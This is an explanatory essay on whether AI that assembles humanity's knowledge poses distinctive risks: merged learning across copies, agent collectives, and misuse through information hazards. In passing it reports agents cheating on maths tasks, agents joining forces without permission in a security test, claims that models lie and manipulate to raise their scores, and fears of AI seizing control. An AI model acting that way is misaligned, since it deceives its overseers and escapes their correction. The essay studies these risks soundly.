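# AI systems that gather humanity's knowledge: whether they pose distinctive risks and how the knowledge could be misused

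## What it means for an AI system to gather the world's knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of human writing, such as encyclopaedias, textbooks, scientific papers, news, forum threads and program code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. A model of this kind holds a large part of the written record and can answer questions from it directly, and a company can run as many copies of the model as its computers can support.

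Three worries follow from this. The first is that copies of an AI system, if they share what each of them learns, might come to act as one mind with more experience than any person could collect. The second is that people might use the assembled knowledge to do great harm, for instance with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The third is that the capability may spread to many actors, some of them malicious, or stay with a few who abuse it. These worries call for different evidence, and an answer to one tells us little about the others.

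People hoped to gather all knowledge in one place before computers existed. In *World Brain*, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, stored on microfilm, that would open the "whole human memory" to every individual. He wanted exact duplicates kept in places as far apart as Peru and Iceland in case any were destroyed, and he thought the common understanding the encyclopaedia produced might dissolve human conflict. He also feared knowledge "monopolised in the wrong hands". Wells's encyclopaedia was meant for people to read, however, and a language model holds its material quite differently.

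### How training leaves knowledge in the weights

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, describes layers of simple processing nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection between them. In training, the program receives a passage of text, predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and compares its prediction with the actual text. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

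A language model that predicts text well must have weights that somehow make "Ulaanbaatar" likely after "The capital of Mongolia is". The same weights must also help predict sentences about Mongolian winters and railways. The model stores the fact as a tendency that many weights produce together, rather than as an entry someone made in a table.

Experiments that follow single facts through training show that learning is untidy. In *LMEnt* (2025), researchers tested a small model on a set of factual questions every 20,000 training steps. The model had learned some facts by the first test, and after that it kept gaining some and losing others. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which trained several small models on Wikipedia, indicates that models usually do not learn facts in isolation, so text that never states the answer to a question can still help a model produce it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch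 Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work that places factual knowledge in one component of each layer, and other work that edits facts by changing the network. Still, nobody can produce a full list of the knowledge a large model contains.

People who use a library or a search engine have to read and combine the sources themselves, whereas an AI model composes an answer for them. It can combine material from fields whose specialists seldom read each other's work, explain it at the user's level, and apply it to their particular case. But a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares two models' answers to a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. Both models had presumably trained on plenty of text about coffee. The one that answered immediately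 proposed a sugar cube and justified it at some length, while the one trained to write out intermediate steps tried a pencil and a candle before settling on coffee beans.

Models also have faults that a library does not. They sometimes present inaccurate statements as fact, they usually cannot trace a claim to its source text, and their weights contain nothing written after training ended. Developers give models access to newer information by connecting them to web search or a database. The resulting product works partly like a library, which is why specialists distinguish the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains one or more models.

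### Copies, agents and open weights

A trained model is a file that a computer can duplicate exactly. When a million people use a chatbot, the company runs many copies of one model, all with the same weights. The copies differ only in the text they are given. If a user mentions her dog's name to one copy, the others do not receive it, and neither will the copy that serves her tomorrow, unless the system saves the name and supplies it again.

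An agent is a model that has been given a task and connected to tools, so that it can act over many steps. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. This changes how AI can be misused, because an agent can carry out some of the work itself, while a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

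An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish such models from closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. More people can access open-weight models, users can customise them further and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor easily see how they are used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats release as irreversible. A hosting site can delete the file, but not the copies people have already saved. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests.

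### Fixed models and models that go on learning

People usually conflate two situations when they talk about AI "learning from us". In the usual case, a developer trains a model, tests it and releases it with its weights fixed. The weights are still the same after a billion conversations, and the developer has to release a new version to add anything.

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing with its experience after release. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research published since 2020, treats the move from static training to continual learning as the central problem of its field. The obstacle is partly institutional. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark results, adversarial reviews, integration tests and outside approvals, all tied to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the tests strictly describe a different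 model.

Some companies update their models so often that there is little difference between a model with fixed weights and one that keeps learning. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, turns users' interactions with its Composer model into training data, and describes a process that can produce a new version every five hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while it runs, but over a month of updates the model continues to learn from its users.

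In a middle case, the weights stay frozen and the system stores what it learns outside them. An agent can keep notes on what worked and consult them next time. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies frozen agents that learn from feedback in this broad sense. An operator can read or delete such notes much more easily than a change to the weights.

A model that alters its own weights does not necessarily build up knowledge over time. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights the means to edit some of them. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The work covers one family of models and has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent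 replication.

### Three meanings of "hive mind"

The phrase "hive mind" attaches itself to all of this, and it covers three quite separate things.

Gathering the world's knowledge can mean that copies of an AI system merge what they learn. Each copy learns from different experience, and the resulting changes go into one set of weights that all of them then use. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that digital copies could learn together in this way, while people cannot. Autocompletion in the code editor Cursor comes fairly close. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the suggestions people accept and reject to improve the model. If a programmer in Lagos rejects a clumsy suggestion, a programmer in Oslo may be less likely to see it after an update. Unlike in Hinton's argument, one central training process learns from the traffic of all the copies, rather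 than each copy learning separately.

The phrase can also mean agents that share findings through messages, as human colleagues do, but faster. Suppose three agents are planning a family's holiday, and one discovers that the ferry does not run on Tuesdays. It writes this in a shared file, and the other two plan around it. The agents' weights don't change, so the discovery is lost if somebody deletes the file.

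Lastly, models can give the same answers without any contact. A chatbot asked for a metaphor about time will very probably mention a river. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made this meaning prominent by claiming that 25 models' answers to such a request formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from three companies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other images appeared more rarely still.

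The concentration is real in this example, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so the example makes the claim look stronger than it is. A larger gap is that the original study collected no human answers. Many people would also say "river", and without knowing how many, we cannot tell how much of the sameness comes from the models. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence fails to establish the effect, not that the effect is imaginary. Even a solid finding of sameness would not show that models cooperate, because models can give the same answers without communicating. Sameness could, however, make many systems fail together, or narrow what people write with their help.

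### What would make a risk distinctive

People could learn dangerous things long before language models existed, so anyone who calls a model's risk distinctive has to say what the model adds. This is usually called marginal risk, the risk beyond what libraries, search engines, experts and existing models already make possible.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure, borrowed from computer security, for judging the misuse of open models. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. She next asks for evidence of what open models add, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six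 demonstrated an increase in risk by itself, although their conclusions could still be correct. In a plainer account for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they call an MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed ones or with web search.

The procedure gives different results for different misuses. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, since attackers had had such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person on a phone or laptop, and plausible defences looked difficult. Both judgments date from February 2024. The one on security flaws also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools,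 so it does not show how risky the much stronger models of 2026 are.

A harmless example illustrates the comparison. Suppose a man wants to know why the plaster in his stone cellar keeps flaking, and how to fix it in a house built on clay. The answer is in the library, scattered across a chapter on lime mortar, a leaflet on drainage and a text on how salts move through masonry. Finding the pieces and fitting them together would take him ten hours. A model gives him a decent answer in ten minutes, though everything he learns from it was already in the library.

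How much this time saving matters depends on the rest of the job. If repairing the damp cellar also takes 200 hours of digging and plastering, the model has cut the total from 210 hours to a little over 200, which is less than 5%. Plastering also relies largely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and written instructions do not fully convey. If reading was the whole job, the saving is 98%. The saving also depends on what the man would have used instead. With a search engine he might have needed two hours, which would make the model twelve times faster instead of sixty. If a closed model already answers in ten minutes, an open one that does the same adds no speed. It may add privacy and answer requests that the closed model would refuse, which matters little for repairing a cellar but a good deal to someone who intends harm.

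This arithmetic leaves out people who would never have spent ten hours in the library. Those who would have given up after one evening get an answer from the model that they would not otherwise have had, and they are the main concern when the knowledge is dangerous. But the ten-minute figure holds only if the answer is correct. A novice may be unable to tell whether it is, and checking could send him back to the library.

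Marginal risk is a flawed measure because the baseline moves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. In the cellar example, if every new model cut the time its predecessor needed by a fifth, the ten hours would shrink to just over one after ten models. New models therefore need to be compared with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model.

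The framework also fits some of the three worries better than others. It addresses deliberate misuse of known kinds, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has yet understood or weigh the benefits of release against the risks. Copies acting as one mind would have no good precedent to use as a baseline. The relevant comparison for the abuse of power by a few holders is with other concentrations of power, not with a library.

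### The kinds of evidence

Support for the idea that copies of an AI system could act as one mind comes from theoretical arguments, experiments in which researchers merge models or let agents exchange messages, and some case reports of agents in use. An experiment can show that a mechanism works at laboratory scale, but the claim that it would work across a vast population of copies still rests on argument.

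The evidence on the misuse of assembled knowledge is the most varied. It includes theory about information hazards (the risks of spreading true information), expert forecasts, and case reports of actual misuse. It also includes trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Because no one can complete a real attack as an experiment, these trials measure substitutes, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task.

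Researchers can measure the spread of AI abilities by how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how much it costs others to reproduce an ability. Abuse by a few holders of an ability is much harder to observe from outside, and the case for worrying about it is based mostly on argument and the history of other powerful technologies.

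## The argument that copies which share their learning form one mind

The best-known argument for treating the copies of an AI system as a single learner comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, which include language models. He left Google in May 2023, partly to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and has since made the argument in lectures and interviews.

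Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a short written statement, begins with hardware. If a computer breaks, its programs can run on another one. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of that one brain and dies with it. A program that can move to another machine can also run on thousands of machines at once, and the argument builds on this. Put together from his statement and interviews, it has six steps:

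1. Many computers can run exactly the same model, with the same weights.
2. Each copy sees different data and works out how it would change its weights to absorb that data.
3. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and every copy changes its weights by the average.
4. Each copy now benefits from what all the others learned.
5. People cannot do this. Someone who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through a long and painful process of teaching.
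6. Digital systems are therefore probably far better than people at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent.

Hinton called the exchange in step 3 "very democratic" in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. At a conference in Las Vegas, he described a human version in which everyone in the room would take a course in a different subject, they would average the results, and then they would all know every subject (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*).

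For each weight in the model, the averaging follows this formula:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2 + \dots + \Delta w_N}{N}$$

Here $w_{\text{old}}$ is the weight's value before the exchange, which is the same in every copy, and $N$ is the number of copies. $\Delta w_1$ is the change the first copy would make based on its own data, $\Delta w_2$ is the second copy's change, and so on. All the copies then adopt $w_{\text{new}}$. For example, if a weight is 0.50 and three copies compute changes of +0.04, +0.02 and −0.03, the mean change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in all three. The system does this for every weight in the model.

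To conclude from the six steps that the copies form one mind, we must also assume that the sharing is fast, that merging preserves what each copy learned, and that copies with the same knowledge will pursue the same goals. Any of these could be true without the others. The case for speed is strong, the case for preservation depends on how the copies merge, and the case for common goals is weak.

### How fast copies can share

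In the Kantrowitz interview, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, according to one person's notes on a Hinton lecture, published as *Hinton*. Both figures are rough. In an interview with Scott Pelley, reposted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton estimated that the biggest chatbots have a trillion connections and the human brain has 100 trillion. He took the chatbots' wider knowledge as a sign that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

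At 100 bits a sentence, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need roughly 1,600 years to say them all. A data-centre connection that carries 100 gigabits a second would deliver a trillion bits in ten seconds.

This comparison gives an upper limit on the knowledge that one such exchange could pass on, and the real amount may be far smaller. The size of the exchange depends on how many weights the model has, not on how much the copies have learned, so a copy that has learned nothing still sends a value for each of its trillion weights. If a copy has just read a novel of 10,000 sentences, at 100 bits a sentence, its update can hold at most a million bits about the novel, which is a millionth of what it sends. If a second copy has read the same novel, its update adds very little.

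Counting bits can make people look just as impressive. If a million people read the same ten-thousand-sentence novel, they read ten billion sentences in total, or a trillion bits, but together they have learned the contents of only one book.

Copies do have a large advantage, though it doesn't depend on the trillion figure. At five seconds a sentence, each of the million readers spends about fourteen hours on the novel, but once one model has learned it, copying that model's file gives the new copy the same knowledge.

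The fast exchange has two limits that Hinton's comparison leaves out. It works only among copies of the same model, because a given weight in ChatGPT's model has no counterpart in Claude's. Rival companies' models would have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do, so averaging could at most produce one merged learner for each model. Also, copies can share experience only after they have had it. A thousand copies following a two-year drug trial would still wait two years for the result.

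### What averaging preserves

Averaging works very well during training. Developers split each batch of text among many copies and average the proposed changes after every step. Every copy begins the step with the same weights, so in the plainest form of the method the average is exactly the change that one model would have made after processing the whole batch. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and that is a fair description of training. But a thousand copies in training amount to one model that processes text a thousand times faster. There is hardly anything to merge because the copies have separate experiences for only a moment at a time.

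When copies work in different places for a month before merging, however, each copy's later changes build on its own earlier ones, which the other copies lack. Averaging then produces a set of weights that no copy has ever used, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will work well. Even in the small example above, the third copy's weight went up, although its own data would have lowered it.

The formula also dilutes rare lessons. Suppose one copy out of 1,000 learns that a certain valve sticks in cold weather, and the others propose no change to the weights concerned. After averaging, every copy receives a thousandth of that one copy's change. A single round of averaging therefore doesn't guarantee what Hinton describes in a quote in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". Training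 gets around the problem by repetition, since a model that still gets a fact wrong will be corrected again the next time the fact comes up, but a copy at work may see the valve stick only once. Engineers could magnify its change before merging, but doing this for all 1,000 copies would make the changes more likely to interfere with one another.

Some lessons also contradict each other. One office may want invoices to go to the manager before the client, and another may want the reverse. A merged model has to learn which rule belongs to which office, or the two changes will partly cancel out. Experiments would have to measure how much of each lesson survives merging in practice, including by methods other than averaging.

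### Superintelligence without self-improving code

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has taken the argument further than Hinton. In November 2025 he interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever suggested thinking of a superintelligence as a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who doesn't know much yet but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would do part of this learning after release, by trial and error in real jobs.

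Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, replied that such a learner might become superintelligent just by being put to work. Copies of one model would take different jobs throughout the economy, learn all of them at the same time, and then combine what they had learned into one model that could do every job. The gain would come from pooled experience, so it would not require AI systems to rewrite their own code into successively better versions, as many forecasts of a sudden leap in AI assume they will.

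He asked Sutskever whether he therefore expected an "intelligence explosion" from broad deployment. Sutskever's answer was mostly about economics. He thought rapid growth was likely, because companies will have strong reasons to use an AI that learns quickly and exists in many copies. But he added that the world is large and its parts move at different speeds, that regulation might hold deployment back, and that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He said the pace was hard to predict. He neither endorsed nor rejected the claim that merging would make the model superintelligent.

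Patel later argued that because human-level learners exist, and so do digital computers that can copy and merge, a system combining the two should be physically possible. This is a good argument that nothing rules out such a system, but it doesn't show when or how one could be built. Sutskever said in the same interview that present models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have practised to new situations. He expects current methods to make some progress and then stall, and says that nobody knows how to build the kind of system that would matter most.

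It is also unclear that a model able to do every job would be superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Such organisations already employ lawyers, engineers and accountants. A merged model that did each of these jobs as well as a good employee would have broader skills than any one person. To outperform the organisation, it would have to gain something from having all the knowledge in one place, for example by noticing that a legal problem has an engineering solution. Patel assumes a gain of this kind without showing how large it would be.

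In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) himself doubts that pooled experience would let one company pull far ahead of its competitors. He expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might not see anything important that the others had missed. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose each job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a particular useful lesson. If 1,000 copies do one job each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, and with 10,000 copies the chance is above 99.99%. Another million copies would add almost nothing on that lesson and could contribute only on much rarer ones. Patel also expects competitors to work out quickly how any breakthrough was made, as they have before.

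His essay also describes a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model". This is a hive mind in the sense of copies that merge their learning, but they would merge it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others, rather than by averaging. Distillation avoids some of the problems with the formula, since the agents need not have matching weights and the developer can choose which lessons to keep. But it loses part of the advantage that Hinton describes. He says that brains and other analog hardware learn by imitating another system's outputs, and that this is slow. Machines can produce and read outputs much faster than people can, but distillation passes on only what shows up in those outputs.

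### Whether models in use learn this way

The closest documented case among widely used products is autocompletion in the code editor Cursor, where what the model learns from some users reaches all the others through its weights. It falls short of what Hinton and Patel have in mind, partly because a central process does the training and partly because an accepted or rejected suggestion carries much less information than an employee picks up in a month. If Cursor's model is a merged learner, it is a narrow one that learns what programmers like to see next.

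General-purpose chatbots appear not to do even this much, although a company can save conversations and use them to train a later model. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that human-level AI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, and gave continual learning as an example, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. Continual learning was still an open problem ten months later. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, sets out four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. A summary of the essay on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), lists continual learning among the remaining weaknesses of current models and reports that researchers disagree about whether to extend existing designs or look for new ones.

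Patel predicted in December 2025 that companies would release something called continual learning within a year, that it would count as progress, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He expects it to improve gradually, with no single moment when somebody solves it. His example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher thought this would be easy to train for. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a separate training process for every such small task, whereas a human assistant just learns it.

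Developers also have reasons not to use the technique even where it works. A model that updates every hour changes faster than developers can test and approve it. If it learns from everybody, some people will deliberately feed it falsehoods. And a law firm may not want its methods to appear in answers to its competitors. Agents that keep written notes avoid most of these difficulties, since the operator controls who sees the notes.

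The merging of experience that Hinton describes is routine in training and exists in a limited form in at least one popular product. No general-purpose assistant is known to learn while in use and share what it learns with all its copies by updating their weights. Companies are putting a lot of effort into building one, so that could change quickly, but for now the argument is about a possible system.

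### General ability from many specialised agents

Agents can also form a collective without merging their weights. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call one version of this "patchwork AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that it would arrive as one model, built by one institution that could test it before release. On the patchwork hypothesis, it might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability by itself.

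Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes the report. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. These agents pool their findings by sending messages, which is slower than exchanging weights directly. However, they can be different models from different companies, whereas weight averaging is limited to copies of a single model.

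The reasons to expect such networks are largely economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper, specialised agents where they are good enough, along with systems that send each task to the right agent. Shared technical standards already let agents find tools and send one another requests. If connecting agents becomes almost free, they could quickly form a dense network. Tomašev and colleagues think the network might acquire general ability without a central coordinator, and that people might not notice when it happens. They propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems that no single member could, across a broad enough range of fields.

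The financial report shows only that division of labour lets a group do things no member could do alone, which is true of any company. The hypothesis requires a network that can take on almost any task, including ones nobody set it up for. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, an ixbt.com article on a later version of the proposal, reports that the DeepMind researchers concede there is no convincing evidence of such a system yet, and that AGI may still arrive as a single model. They argue that the rules should exist before the collective abilities do, because networks of agents are getting more complex.

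RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* goes much further and claims that a distributed superintelligence "is already here", because many models and agents together achieve things that no single model can. A postal service would also meet that test, because its workers together achieve things that no single worker can. The claim would need evidence that the agents outperform large human organisations at a wide range of tasks, but RAND's key points describe how widely AI has spread and don't include such a comparison.

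Larger collectives also have drawbacks. *From AGI to ASI* counts large collectives of agents among its four routes to superintelligence, and so does Genewein, but according to the ixbt.com summary of his essay, *Что будет после AGI*, coordination losses grow with the number of agents, and errors can spread between them. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, while 1,000 agents form 499,500. Tomašev and colleagues answer that a digital coordinator could deal with every member directly, without layers of managers, but it would still have to read what they send. If a million agents each report 100 words, it would have 100 million words to read, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

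The proposed safeguards changed between the two versions. The 2025 paper relies mainly on markets in which agents would trade inside controlled environments, separated from the open internet and from real financial systems. It adds checks on individual agents, monitoring and regulation. According to ixbt.com, the later version proposes detecting sudden jumps in collective ability, containing them by cutting the network into isolated segments, and establishing who is liable. Every agent would carry a cryptographic identifier linked to a responsible owner, so that liability could be traced. The researchers admit that this infrastructure does not exist on the scale required, and that people can copy or forge identifiers.

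Other researchers think a society is the right model for advanced AI in any case. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect AGI to come through societies of agents and people, and compare this with earlier evolutionary transitions, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), published in *Science*, similarly claims that intelligence is social and plural by nature, and cites findings that advanced models simulate something like a conversation among several parties while they reason. If that is right, "one mind" may be a poor description even of a single model. The practical question is whether the members of a collective would act together, which depends on their goals.

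### From shared knowledge to shared goals

Agents with the same knowledge can still have opposing goals, because knowing how to achieve something doesn't determine what an agent will try to achieve. Two chess players who have read all the same books still want to beat each other. Similarly, two copies of a model could know exactly the same things about house prices and be given opposing jobs. A company could have one copy sell a house for as much as possible, while the buyer has the other try to pay as little as possible.

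A better argument for expecting copies to agree is that weights determine a model's habits, such as how cautious it is or whether it cuts corners, as well as its knowledge. Copies that average their weights end up with the same habits as well as the same facts. A bad habit that one copy picked up could spread to the others, although averaging might also dilute it. Researchers have found that some traits do pass between models. Tomašev and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they remark in passing, without offering evidence, that agents may be copies of one base model, "reducing misalignment within the collective".

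Copies with identical dispositions can still come into conflict when each has a goal about itself. If every copy is disposed to reduce pollution, they all want the same state of the world and have a reason to cooperate. But if every copy is disposed to get a high score on its own task, and there are not enough computers for all of them, they become rivals.

Groups of agents have disagreed among themselves. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that when Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems, they split into cheaters and non-cheaters. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, published by War on the Rocks, notes that when OpenAI agents joined forces without permission in a security test in the summer of 2026, some refused to take part. Such splits are most informative when the agents are copies of one model, because they then show that the same weights can produce opposite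 behaviour in different circumstances. Disagreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since the OpenAI agents who were willing went ahead anyway.

Models could instead share goals because they were trained in similar ways. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots on human judgments, but this is his own interpretation of the evidence. If he is right, models could have similar motives without exchanging weights or messages. They might cooperate when it raises all their scores, and the risk would exist even if continual learning never worked.

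Hinton's own fear about control also doesn't depend on merging. He worries, as he explained in the 2023 talk that Brown reported, that an AI system able to set itself intermediate goals will realise that gaining more control helps with almost any task. That reasoning applies to a single model as much as to a million copies. In his written statement, Hinton says that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control, and that the most urgent research question in AI is how to make sure it never wants to. Merged learning would make such a system more capable, but it doesn't explain why the system would want control.

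A collective can also do harm when its members have no common goal. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a group agent, such as a corporation, may have different motives from its members. Traders who each sell to protect their own savings can cause a crash that none of them wanted. AI agents that trade for their owners could cause one faster, whether or not they share weights.

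## The argument that assembled public knowledge is more dangerous than its parts

The worry about misuse applies even to a single model with fixed weights, if it holds a large part of what people have published and a malicious person can question it. Copies don't have to merge, and agents don't have to cooperate. The usual reassurance is that developers train models mostly on public text, so a person can learn little from a model that they couldn't find in a library.

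The counterargument is that some facts are harmless apart and dangerous together. Until recently, anyone who wanted to combine them had to find them in scattered places, recognise that they belonged together and join them correctly. Few people who wished to do harm had both the patience and the training to do this. A model does it in minutes, so it can make public knowledge more dangerous without adding new facts.

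The argument may be right that public facts combine into something dangerous but wrong that the work of assembling them is what holds people back. Those who failed to use the facts may have lacked materials or manual skill, and would then have failed even with a perfect set of notes. There is good historical evidence that public facts can combine dangerously, but much thinner evidence on whether assembling them was the obstacle.

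### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The many types he distinguishes include data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a well-prepared person can develop without the details. Just showing that something is possible can sometimes create a hazard, because others will then think it worth trying.

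An attention hazard arises when somebody singles out a potent idea from many, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and must search for one that suits him. Suppose the public record contains 1,000 schemes, of which ten would work, and each takes a month to study properly. A person who studies them in random order will need about seven and a half years, on average, to reach one that works. With a shortlist of 20 that is drawn entirely from that record and includes all ten, he will need about two months.

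The idea of an attention hazard applies particularly well to language models, because people ask a model to compare options as readily as they ask it for facts. Attention hazards also make "it was public already" an incomplete defence. But the shortlist saves time only if it is good, and a model that confidently recommends the wrong 20 schemes would waste nearly two years of its user's time.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard arises when an adversary becomes stronger by learning something. An information infrastructure misuse hazard arises when a system serves a harmful purpose by working as its builders intended. His example is a twenty-first-century Stalin whose security service could search everybody's old emails. A model that explains chemistry to a poisoner is also working as intended. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new destructive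 powers, whoever their enemies are. Bostrom notes that such progress usually draws on several fields.

Bostrom's catalogue has no separate entry for harm that comes from combining facts, and he does not try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are. He also gives reasons to be cautious about secrecy: ignorance has its own dangers, restrictions have often served the people who impose them, and clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

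### Fish oil and cold fingers

Medicine provides the clearest demonstration that public facts can add up to something nobody has noticed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work although no one has drawn them. His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how he proceeded:

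1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's disease and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. He then searched for articles about those properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's disease.
3. These articles showed that fish oil in the diet makes blood less thick and red cells more flexible.
4. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

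The inference is easy once the facts are brought together, but they never had been. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on how fish oil affects the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease. He found virtually no references from either group to the other. The standard methods of tracing related articles did not reveal the connection either, and he had found it by trial and error.

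Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed their hands to cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack began rose from about 31 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease benefited. Five of the 11 such patients who took fish oil no longer had attacks when exposed to cold, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

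Swanson took the trial as support for his main point in a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*. That seems fair, although the trial was small. But his reading had produced only a hypothesis, and finding out which patients the oil would help took an experiment.

By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could list seven examples in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported results consistent with the link. They also explained why there should be many more examples. Scientists cope with a growing literature by dividing into specialties, but the number of possible connections between specialties grows faster than the number of specialties. A hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. For most pairs, nobody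 reads the literature of both specialties, but a large model's training text probably covers both for nearly every pair.

Undiscovered knowledge can be a conclusion that no one has yet drawn from published work. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, also includes published refutations that people have overlooked and evidence that is weak in each paper but strong in total. Methods for finding such knowledge are not limited to finding cures. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, mentions that Swanson also applied his methods to the subject of viruses as weapons.

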